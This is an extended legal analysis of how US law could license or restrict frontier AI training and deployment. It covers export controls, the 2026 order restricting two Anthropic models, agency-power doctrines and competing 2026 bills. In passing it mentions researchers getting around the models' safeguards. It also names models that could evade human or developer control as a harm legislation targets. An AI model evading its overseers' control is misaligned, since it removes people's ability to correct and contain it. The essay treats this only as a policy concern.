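The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. Among other things, the act lets a president give military contracts priority over civilian ones and collect information on whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department has long used this second power to survey particular industries. In September 2024 BIS, the department's export control bureau, proposed to make the AI reports quarterly, each covering the company's plans for the next six months.

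Critics objected that Biden was using a law about military supply to supervise the safety of a mostly civilian technology. Permanent reporting by an industry's leading companies also differs from a one-time survey of the industry. If a court had applied the major questions doctrine, the government would have had to find clear authorization in a provision that Congress wrote without AI in mind.

The rule would probably still have survived a legal challenge. Congress had expressly given presidents the power to collect information, and advanced AI has obvious military uses. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report, and a company could start training without waiting for a reply, so it is hard to see the rule as transforming the American economy. The same provision would not have supported a license requirement, because it did not include a power to forbid training.

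The courts never had to decide the question because Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had finalized its proposal. He had campaigned on repealing the order.

### The January 2025 rule on chips and weights

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued a much more ambitious rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Under the rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, companies needed a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries were limited to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, although approved data center operators could exceed that limit. License applications for China and other countries under arms embargoes were likely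 to be refused.

The rule also covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. A company needed a license to send such weights to most countries, but it did not need one to train a model of any size in the United States or to sell access to it from there.

The chip controls had a firm basis in the act, because a chip shipped to Malaysia is plainly an export. The economic stakes were very large, but Congress had clearly given the department power over exports. Opponents had a better argument against the ceilings for friendly countries, because the act allows officials to restrict exports only as far as necessary and after fully considering the economic effects. The legal basis for the controls on weights was also less certain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that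 the act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A chip blueprint easily fits this definition, but a file of weights is closer to a finished product, and the rule left open whether a model itself counted as technology.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said it acted because the rule would have held back American innovation and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but did not concede any legal defect in the rule.

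### The voluntary framework and the order to Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order left officials to define which models were "covered". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

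The order also stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. It cited no statute giving such a power, so it could not lawfully have done so. According to a June analysis in Just Security, the courts would immediately stop any permit system without plausible backing in a statute.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found some statutory backing for restricting access to two models. On June 12 he wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to the letter, which Reuters saw (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted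 to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn). Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. But it could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to proactively look for security risks and address them, among other things.

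On the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI, which had not received a letter itself, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

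### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration is in effect licensing AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he writes that it now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. He considers the order to Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether a developer could also share its models with foreign governments.

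Conner is right about the pressure, but OpenAI would have broken no law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, whereas a developer who trained above the specimen license's threshold without approval would break the law. The 2026 arrangement also applies to release and access rather than training, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained their models before the government stepped in.

That informality makes the arrangement hard to challenge in court. A plaintiff usually needs an order or a rule to sue over, and a request that a company has accepted is neither. A developer could argue that the request was really a threat, but it would be accusing officials whose approval it will want for its next model.

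### How well export law fits an AI model

Lutnick's letter was at least a formal order. According to Mayer Brown, it rested on Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. BIS often uses such letters, known as "is informed" letters, to stop particular shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one to restrict access to an AI model worldwide.

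A June article in Lawfare called the legal framework plausible on its face, which seems fair. Export law covers information as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Section 4817 also expressly mentions telling a person that an export requires a license, so the letter was an acceptable kind of document to use.

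Its biggest weakness is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model's weights. They send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

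The government could answer that the model's replies are the export, since a user might receive working code for a cyberattack. But an essay for Harvard Law Review notes that the letter restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their output would reveal. BIS has also said that potential access to information alone does not count as its release.

The regulation on military intelligence has a different problem. It concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied equally to civilians from countries such as Canada and Norway. Officials may have reasoned that a Chinese agency could pose as one of these civilians, but that reasoning would apply to almost any online service.

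Section 4817 also sets conditions that Lutnick may not have met. The secretary may control only technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government could point to a 2018 notice in which BIS asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that notice named AI only as a broad category to consider, more than seven years before Anthropic released Fable 5.

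It is unclear whether a court would have treated the order as a major question. Several of Roberts's warning signs were present. BIS had reversed its long-held view, and Congress was still considering whether to grant the power. The letter concerned one company, but if remote access to a model is an export, BIS could require licenses for nearly every American AI service with foreign customers. On the other hand, the export statute is recent, BIS uses it constantly, and the agency routinely judges the military risks of new technology.

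The national security setting also helps the government. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that area, where Congress tends to give presidents wide discretion. Three justices did apply it to the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources*, but they relied heavily on Congress's control of taxation, and an export license imposes no tax. An order licensing remote access is more likely to lose because a court rules that remote access is not an export under an ordinary reading of the statute, which would let the court avoid the dispute over the doctrine.

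### Export controls and training inside the United States

None of this would let BIS impose the specimen license. Suppose BIS told every developer to get approval before starting a run above 10^26 operations, and an American company planned such a run in Ohio with American staff, for American customers. Nothing would cross a border and no foreign person would receive anything. The act also covers "in-country transfers", but that term means a change of user or use within a foreign country. BIS would be using a statute about exports to claim a general power over domestic research, much as EPA tried to do with the word "system". Kagan's approach would probably lead to the same result, because such a rule would not fit the rest of the act.

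BIS could still make domestic training harder through the deemed export rule. If 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers were foreign nationals without permanent residence, a control on the model's technology would force the laboratory to get licenses for them or keep them away from the work. That might delay a project by months. But the laboratory could go ahead with the other 700, however dangerous the model was, and a competitor that employed only Americans would not need a license.

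The Defense Production Act is no better as a basis for the specimen license. It lets a president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and, under strict conditions, allocate scarce materials. A president might try to use it to reserve accelerators for defense contractors during a shortage. But a permanent ban on unapproved training would have little to do with shortages, and a court would almost certainly require clearer authorization from Congress.

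### Suing under the Export Control Reform Act

Companies that object to a federal rule normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 of the export statute, as printed by GovInfo, largely prevents such suits by exempting the Commerce Department's actions under the statute from the rules on public comment and the ordinary provisions for judicial review. One of the two narrow exceptions gives a company the right to a hearing before BIS fines it.

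A company can still bring a constitutional claim, for example about speech. It can also argue that the department acted *ultra vires* ("beyond its powers"), a kind of claim that courts developed and that rarely succeeds. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute.

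The leading recent case on exports is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on a list of restricted customers because it believed the company used forced labor by Uyghurs and other minorities. The company denied this and argued that the department had violated both the export statute and its own regulations. A trial judge refused to suspend the listing because the *ultra vires* claim, that the department had exceeded its legal authority, was unlikely to succeed. The D.C. Circuit agreed. Challengers occasionally win. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the same court ruled against the department under an earlier export law because an official had overturned a judge's decision in a way the law did not allow.

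This changes what happens when a statute is unclear, for example about whether remote use of a model is an export. In an ordinary case, a judge would decide which reading is better. Under the major questions doctrine, the government loses if the answer is unclear, because it needs clear authorization. In an *ultra vires* case, the government would win, because the challenger needs a clear prohibition. The Supreme Court has not said which rule prevails when a case involves both. A challenger to the Anthropic order would therefore do better to emphasize the required interagency process and comment period than the order's general novelty, because those requirements are at least definite commands.

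Anthropic could also have left its models on and raised these arguments as a defense if the government prosecuted. Few companies would take that risk, because a willful violation of the export statute carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, before the court had ruled on whether they were lawful.

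Legion then had a new difficulty, since courts do not decide disputes that are over. They make an exception when the government stops voluntarily and might start again. In *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court decided the case even though EPA had no plans to revive the Clean Power Plan, because the government still defended its right to regulate that way. Legion could make the same argument, and Kessler's July testimony would support it because he defended the process behind the order. But a judge may well prefer to wait for another order before deciding how far export law reaches.

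### Hard to challenge and easy to revoke

The government lost none of these disputes in court, but its record of keeping the measures in force is much worse.

| Measure | Statute | Requirement | Time in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting rule | Defense Production Act | Reports on training runs above 10^26 operations | Under 15 months | Trump revoked Biden's order |
| January 2025 export rule | Export Control Reform Act | Licenses to export advanced chips and certain weights | Four months, mostly before companies had to comply | The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it |
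| June 12, 2026 order | Export Control Reform Act | A license for any foreign person to use two models | 18 days | The Commerce Department lifted it after talks with Anthropic |
| June 2026 framework | None | No legal duty, but a request for early access | Still in place in October 2026 | |

The exemption from ordinary review explains part of this, because it protects an export control from companies that oppose it and also protects a decision to drop the control. In the 1983 airbag case, insurers defeated the repeal of a safety rule because the Transportation Department had not properly explained its decision. A group that wanted to keep the January 2025 rule could not make that argument, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not require the Commerce Department to explain changes to export controls. Presidents can revoke their predecessors' executive orders just as freely.

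Some executive controls last. BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the license requirement was still in place four years later, after a change of president. But that requirement had support from both parties, and Trump has still used his discretion to approve sales of the H20 and H200 in return for payments. A control on AI training would have to survive presidents who disagree about whether it should exist.

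A short-lived measure can still change what companies do. After June 2026, a developer with a very capable model has good reason to call the Commerce Department before launch, whether or not a court would uphold another letter. But the developer's duties depend on what current officials want and how much risk it is willing to take. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would make restrictions easier for companies to challenge than they are now, but the next president could not abolish the system alone.

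## A licensing agency created by Congress after Loper Bright

The major questions doctrine limits agencies and presidents, not Congress, though opponents of AI licensing often cite it as if it ruled out any license requirement. A statute would impose the specimen license requirement, so a judge looking for clear authorization would find it in the act's main sentence.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that licensing AI undoubtedly raises a major question and proposes that Congress explicitly grant the power to do it. The paper adds that the grant need not list every measure the agency may take, as long as those measures plainly fall within it.

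The history of tobacco regulation suggests that a licensing agency is on firmer legal ground when Congress expressly gives it power. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed power over cigarettes under a 1938 law on drugs and medical devices, and in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the claim. In 2009 Congress expressly gave the FDA that power and required companies to get its approval before selling new tobacco products. Companies still sue, but mostly over how the FDA treats their applications. In 2025 the Court unanimously rejected most of a complaint from vaping companies that the agency had unfairly changed its standards during the application process.

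The doctrine would still matter in disputes over the scope of a new act. If Congress gave an agency power over training runs and the agency began to require licenses for new data centers, the agency would again be stretching a statute.

### Why Congress can license training

Congress's commerce power covers much more than sales across state lines. In *Wickard*, the farmer Roscoe Filburn owed a penalty of $117.11 on 239 extra bushels of wheat. His extra wheat made no difference to the national price, but the Court counted the combined effect of all such farmers.

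In *Raich*, federal agents destroyed six marijuana plants that Diane Monson grew in California for her own medical use, as state law allowed. The Court reasoned that some homegrown marijuana would end up in the national market, so Congress could not control that market if it had to exempt home growers.

*Gonzales v. Raich*, the marijuana case, probably fits a laboratory that trains a model only for its own researchers even better than *Wickard v. Filburn*, the wheat case, does, because someone can copy a model's weights and sell them in another state far more easily than they could sell marijuana there.

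Most large training runs don't need such a generous reading. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on the chips in the earlier example would cost about $139 million. The developer would normally buy chips and electricity from other companies and sell access to the model nationwide. Frazier told a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) that developers cannot afford to repeat a months-long run for each state, so one state's rules affect the model that everyone gets. He was arguing against state AI laws and relied more on the founders' design than on the Court's commerce cases, but a government lawyer could use the same fact to defend a federal license.

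The *NFIB* rule against ordering people into a market would not stop Congress from requiring licensed developers to carry insurance or hire outside evaluators. A company could avoid both requirements by staying below the licensing threshold, much as people who do not drive do not need car insurance.

The Court could narrow the commerce power. Justice Thomas has argued since *Lopez* that "commerce" originally meant trade and transport, not manufacturing, and a training run looks more like manufacturing. No majority has taken that view since the 1930s. Congress could guard against a milder narrowing by limiting the act to runs that use chips from another state or country, or that produce models for sale across state lines. In *Lopez*, the Court noted that the gun law it struck down had no such link to interstate commerce. This limit would exclude almost no run above 10^26 operations.

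### The end of Chevron deference

A court that accepts Congress's power to require licenses for AI training must still decide what the act covers. Until 2024, courts often left such questions to agencies.

The rule that courts defer to agencies came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. EPA decided that a whole factory could count as one source, so the owner could replace one piece of equipment without a permit if total emissions did not rise. Environmentalists thought each piece of equipment was a source. The Supreme Court set out two steps. A court first asked whether Congress had answered the question. If not, the court deferred to the agency's answer if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

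*Loper Bright* arose because Congress had let a federal fisheries agency require boats to carry observers but had left unclear whether the owners of herring boats had to pay for them. The agency decided that they did, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and lower courts accepted its reading of the law.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, overruled *Chevron*. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law, and he saw no exception for hard ones. He rejected the theory that an ambiguity in a statute shows Congress wanted the agency to choose the meaning, since Congress may have written the statute badly or failed to foresee the problem. He also objected that *Chevron* let agencies reverse their reading of the same words from one administration to the next.

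Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson. She argued that Congress knows it will leave gaps in its laws and would usually prefer experts to fill them. At oral argument, she had used a future AI law as her example, because judges are poorly placed to answer the technical questions it would raise.

The majority left Congress a way to get much of what Kagan wanted, but Congress has to give the agency discretion expressly in the statute. It can do this, for example, by telling the agency to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". A court must then decide where the agency's discretion ends and whether the agency used it rationally, but the agency makes the choice within those limits.

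### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The specimen license would not have covered those models.

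Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the company had been urging lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10^25, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He thought the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company trains its models more efficiently.

If the licensing agency makes that change and a developer planning a run of 4 × 10^25 operations sues, the outcome will depend on how Congress wrote the act.

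If the act covers training runs "above 10^26 operations" and doesn't let the agency change that number, only Congress can lower it. A developer who challenged an agency rule lowering the threshold would win, and would have won even under *Chevron*, because the number is not ambiguous.

A fixed threshold also leaves open which operations count toward it. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to teach a model to predict text, then 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. The total exceeds the threshold, but neither stage does alone. Anthropic's figures include the later stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Congress could settle the question with a one-sentence definition of "training run" in the act. Without one, judges would now decide whether to add the stages together, and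 they would not have to defer to an agency that preferred to add them.

If the act requires a license to train a "frontier model" without defining the term, the agency might define it as any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A court would probably have accepted that as reasonable under *Chevron*. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would look for the term's best meaning and might well conclude that "frontier" refers to the handful of most capable models at a given time. A threshold of 10^25 would then cover too much, since less skilled developers can use that much compute and still produce a mediocre model.

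The judge could give weight to the agency's view if it was thorough, well reasoned and consistent, but an agency that had used 10^26 the year before would fall short on consistency. Under *Chevron*, an agency could revise its reading of an ambiguous term even after a court had upheld an earlier one. Now a Supreme Court ruling on what "frontier" means would stand until Congress amended the act or the Court overruled itself. That may be the worst feature of this draft, because the technology changes monthly.

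The third draft sets the threshold at 10^26 but expressly lets the agency lower it by rule, to no less than 10^24. The agency must first find that models below the current threshold can carry out major cyberattacks, evade human control, or seriously help someone build a biological weapon. It must also consider how many developers the change would affect and at what cost.

The agency would probably win here because the change to 10^25 falls within the range, Congress plainly gave the agency the choice, and the remaining dispute would be about evidence. Mark and Scher stress that an agency can still lose at this stage if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

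Overtime law offers a precedent. Congress exempted executive and professional employees from overtime pay and told the Labor Department to define those terms. The department's criteria include a minimum salary. In September 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld a minimum of $684 a week because Congress had expressly delegated the definition. Two months later, a trial judge in Texas struck down a rule raising it to $1,128. He thought a minimum that high would in practice replace Congress's focus on the work people did.

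Computation is a similar stand-in, easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. A threshold of 10^25 operations would be defensible if tests showed that models trained with about that much computation could do the harm named in the act. If most of the models covered by a threshold of 10^24 were harmless, the agency might lose in court even though the act allowed that number.

A challenger would argue that computation is a poor measure at any level, and could quote Anthropic. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. This is better evidence against a limit on pretraining computation than against a limit on all operations, including reinforcement learning. McCandlish also called computing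 power an important foundation of AI research but argued that regulation should consider capabilities as well. An agency could reasonably use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine and capability tests to decide which licenses to refuse.

| Draft | Change to 10^25 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^26 | Unlawful without a new act | Misses efficient models |
| "Frontier models", undefined | Uncertain, because a judge picks the best meaning | One ruling could fix the meaning for years |
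| 10^26 with a power to adjust | Probably lawful with good evidence | Slow, and needs a clear standard |

### How much Congress can hand over

A broad express delegation helps an agency under *Loper Bright* but can hurt it under the nondelegation doctrine. If Congress told the agency to define "frontier model" however it thinks best, the agency would have plenty of discretion, but a developer could argue that Congress had given it a legislative decision with no intelligible principle to follow.

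That argument would probably fail under current law, because courts read such a phrase together with the act's purposes. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring regulators to grant radio licenses in the "public interest", a similarly vague standard. The *Consumers' Research* decision on telephone charges shows that a majority of the Court still accepts general standards.

A stricter Court might not uphold Congress's delegation to the agency, and the adjustable threshold is the best protection against such a ruling. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions but may let the executive fill in details or apply a rule once it finds certain facts. An agency that lowers the threshold after finding that smaller models can help build biological weapons is doing roughly that. Limiting the threshold to between 10^24 and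 10^26 operations helps too, although at $2 a chip-hour that range covers training runs costing from $1.4 million to $139 million.

Congress also needs to set a standard for granting licenses. If the act said only that developers need permission, an official could refuse one company and approve its rival without giving a reason. It would be safer to require the agency to grant a license unless it finds a substantial risk of specific harms, and to set a deadline for the decision.

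### Fines without a jury

An agency that licenses training will want to punish developers who train without a license or lie in their applications. Congress could often let an agency's own judges impose fines until *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) restricted that practice.

The Securities and Exchange Commission accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. After a hearing before one of its own judges, it fined him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury in federal court, because the fine was a punishment and the charge closely resembled fraud, for which people had sued in ordinary courts for centuries. The Court left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed a workplace safety agency to impose fines without a jury for violations of technical rules that Congress had newly created.

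Later rulings have depended on the same comparison with older lawsuits. In July 2025, the Third Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration use its own proceedings to fine a paint company for badly packed hazardous cargo. The same month, the Third Circuit required the Labor Department to go to court over a New Jersey farm's broken promises to foreign workers, because that claim resembled a suit for breach of contract.

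A fine for training without a license resembles the one in the hazardous cargo case, since no duty to get a license existed before the act. A fine for lying in an application looks more like a penalty for fraud. The agency might therefore need a jury for the lying charge but not for the unlicensed training charge, even if both concerned the same training run. *Jarkesy* would not give rejected applicants a jury, because refusing a license is not a fine.

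Congress can avoid most of this by requiring the agency to sue in federal court to impose a fine. That would be slower, but perhaps not by much. Under the $1 million daily minimum in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a developer who broke the law for 90 days would owe at least $90 million, and a company facing a fine that large would take the case to court anyway.

### Commissioners the president can fire

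Congress might want to protect AI licensing from political pressure by giving it to a commission. Traditionally, it would have let the president fire commissioners only for neglect of duty or similar misconduct, a protection the Supreme Court upheld for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935.

The Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. President Trump had fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming misconduct. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six justices that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated three functions as executive power: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them, and suing them in federal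 court. An AI licensing commission would perform all three functions.

On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter* with Kagan and Jackson, asked why only monetary policy should get an exception. A new AI agency would have no comparable history.

If a court struck down the agency leaders' protection from removal by the president, the rest of the act would probably remain in force. In 2020, the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau but left the agency in place. Congress could make this outcome more likely by stating in the act that its other provisions remain in effect if one is held invalid.

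The licensing requirement would survive, but its administration would depend on the president. A president who opposed licensing could replace the commissioners with people who approved every application, and a president who disliked a particular company could press them to refuse its license. A president would have less influence over the excise, because the IRS cannot change a rate that Congress has set.

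According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority vote that needs support from both parties. But a minimum could leave the commission unable to act. Trump's firing of a member in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board with too few members to decide cases for most of the year. If that happened to an AI commission, nobody could get a license, and every run above the threshold would be illegal. A president could therefore stop AI development by firing commissioners and nominating no replacements. If the act instead approved applications automatically after 60 days, a president could use the same firings to let every application through without review.

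Justice Gorsuch suggested in his *Slaughter* concurrence that Congress might never have given agencies so much power without the promise of independence. That is a good reason for Congress to write more of the AI licensing rules into the statute itself. A statutory compute threshold and list of grounds for refusing a license would bind commissioners regardless of who appointed them.

### The months it takes to change a rule

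Even a president who supported the license would have trouble keeping its threshold up to date. Mark and Scher set out the ordinary timetable for a significant rule. The White House budget office can review a draft for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. A complex rule may need 180 days for comments, which brings the total to 360.

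If the agency also wants developers to fill in a new form, it must usually get approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days when the final 60-day review is included. Some of the work can overlap with the rulemaking.

If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that took 10^26 operations when the agency began a 360-day rulemaking would take about 5 × 10^25 by the end.

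An agency can skip public comment when it has good cause. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit accepted this justification for rules that let aviation officials revoke the certificates of pilots considered security risks. But courts read the exception narrowly, and in 2022 a trial judge rejected its use for the federal mask mandate on planes and trains. An agency would struggle to claim that more efficient training was an emergency if it had watched efficiency improve for two years.

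Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these procedures. A complete exemption would let the agency act quickly, but the agency would lose public comments, which help it find mistakes and gather evidence before a judge reads its explanation. Congress could instead allow a temporary threshold for 180 days while the agency completes the ordinary process. Or it could write a schedule into the act that halves the threshold each year unless the agency finds the cut unnecessary. After three years of cuts, the threshold would be 1.25 × 10^25, and developers would have no new rule to challenge.

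### The bills and plans of 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, avoids several of these problems. It puts the 10^26 threshold in its text. It also gives the testing program to the Energy Department, whose secretary the president could already fire at will, so *Slaughter* would change little. The bill's practical weakness is that most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the threshold.

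The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would expressly let the agency head redefine "advanced" AI. *Loper Bright* would be a small obstacle to that power, but the nondelegation doctrine would be a larger one unless the final text included firm criteria. After *Slaughter*, the president would also effectively control the definition.

The main safety bill of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

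Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

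Very little in this draft would be vulnerable in court. The government would have to prove its case to a judge before blocking anything, so there would be no licensing decision for a developer to challenge. *Jarkesy* would not apply to an order that only stopped a release. The draft lets laboratories pay their evaluators, which raises a fair worry about bias, but the evaluators could only report a danger, not ban a competitor's model.

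A control that requires a judge to find an imminent risk is much weaker than the sample license. Suppose tests suggested a 1% chance that a model would help someone kill 10,000 people within two years. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but a judge could easily find that the risk was not imminent. Under the sample license, the agency could refuse permission on the same evidence if Congress had made a substantial risk the standard.

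*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That is legally plausible. If Congress let the government block models only through a court, a judge would be less willing to let the commerce secretary do it by letter, as he did to Anthropic in June. In the steel seizure case, several justices ruled against Truman partly because Congress had already considered and rejected the power he used. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

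In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The speed limit is the most novel part. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.

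These proposals differ most in what happens when officials fail to act.

| Proposal | What determines its reach | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen license | 10^26 operations | Large runs cannot start |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Developers probably cannot deploy, because there is no testing program to join |
| Sanders–Casar bill | An official's definition of "advanced" AI | The pause continues |
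| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of specified harms | Developers can release |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a new frontier model to build the next | Developers can go ahead after 60 to 90 days |

Congress has tried both approval and denial as the default for new drugs. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market largely by asking for more information each time the deadline approached. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, and companies have since had to wait for the FDA's approval.

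Amodei's speed limit is closer to the 1938 law. It would be easier to defend than the specimen license because an agency could not hold up a project indefinitely by refusing or failing to decide. But someone would still have to determine when a model is new enough to start the 90-day period. Developers update their models constantly, and a company could describe a large improvement as a minor revision. If Congress left "new frontier model" undefined, a judge would have to decide whether the model qualified, possibly after the 90 days had passed.

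## The encryption software cases: whether a training license restrains speech

Even a licensing act that gives its agency clear powers and sets a clear threshold could fail, because a developer could argue that the act requires the government's permission to speak. The Supreme Court has never decided whether training an AI model is speech. The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to publish it online.

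The outcome depends heavily on the level of scrutiny, meaning how closely a court examines the law. If a law does not burden speech, the court asks only whether it is a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal, and the government nearly always wins. If a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to the message, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, and the government must show a substantial interest and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary. If a law targets speech because of its message, the court applies strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a very close fit between the law and that interest, and most such laws fail.

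### Bernstein's four pages of code

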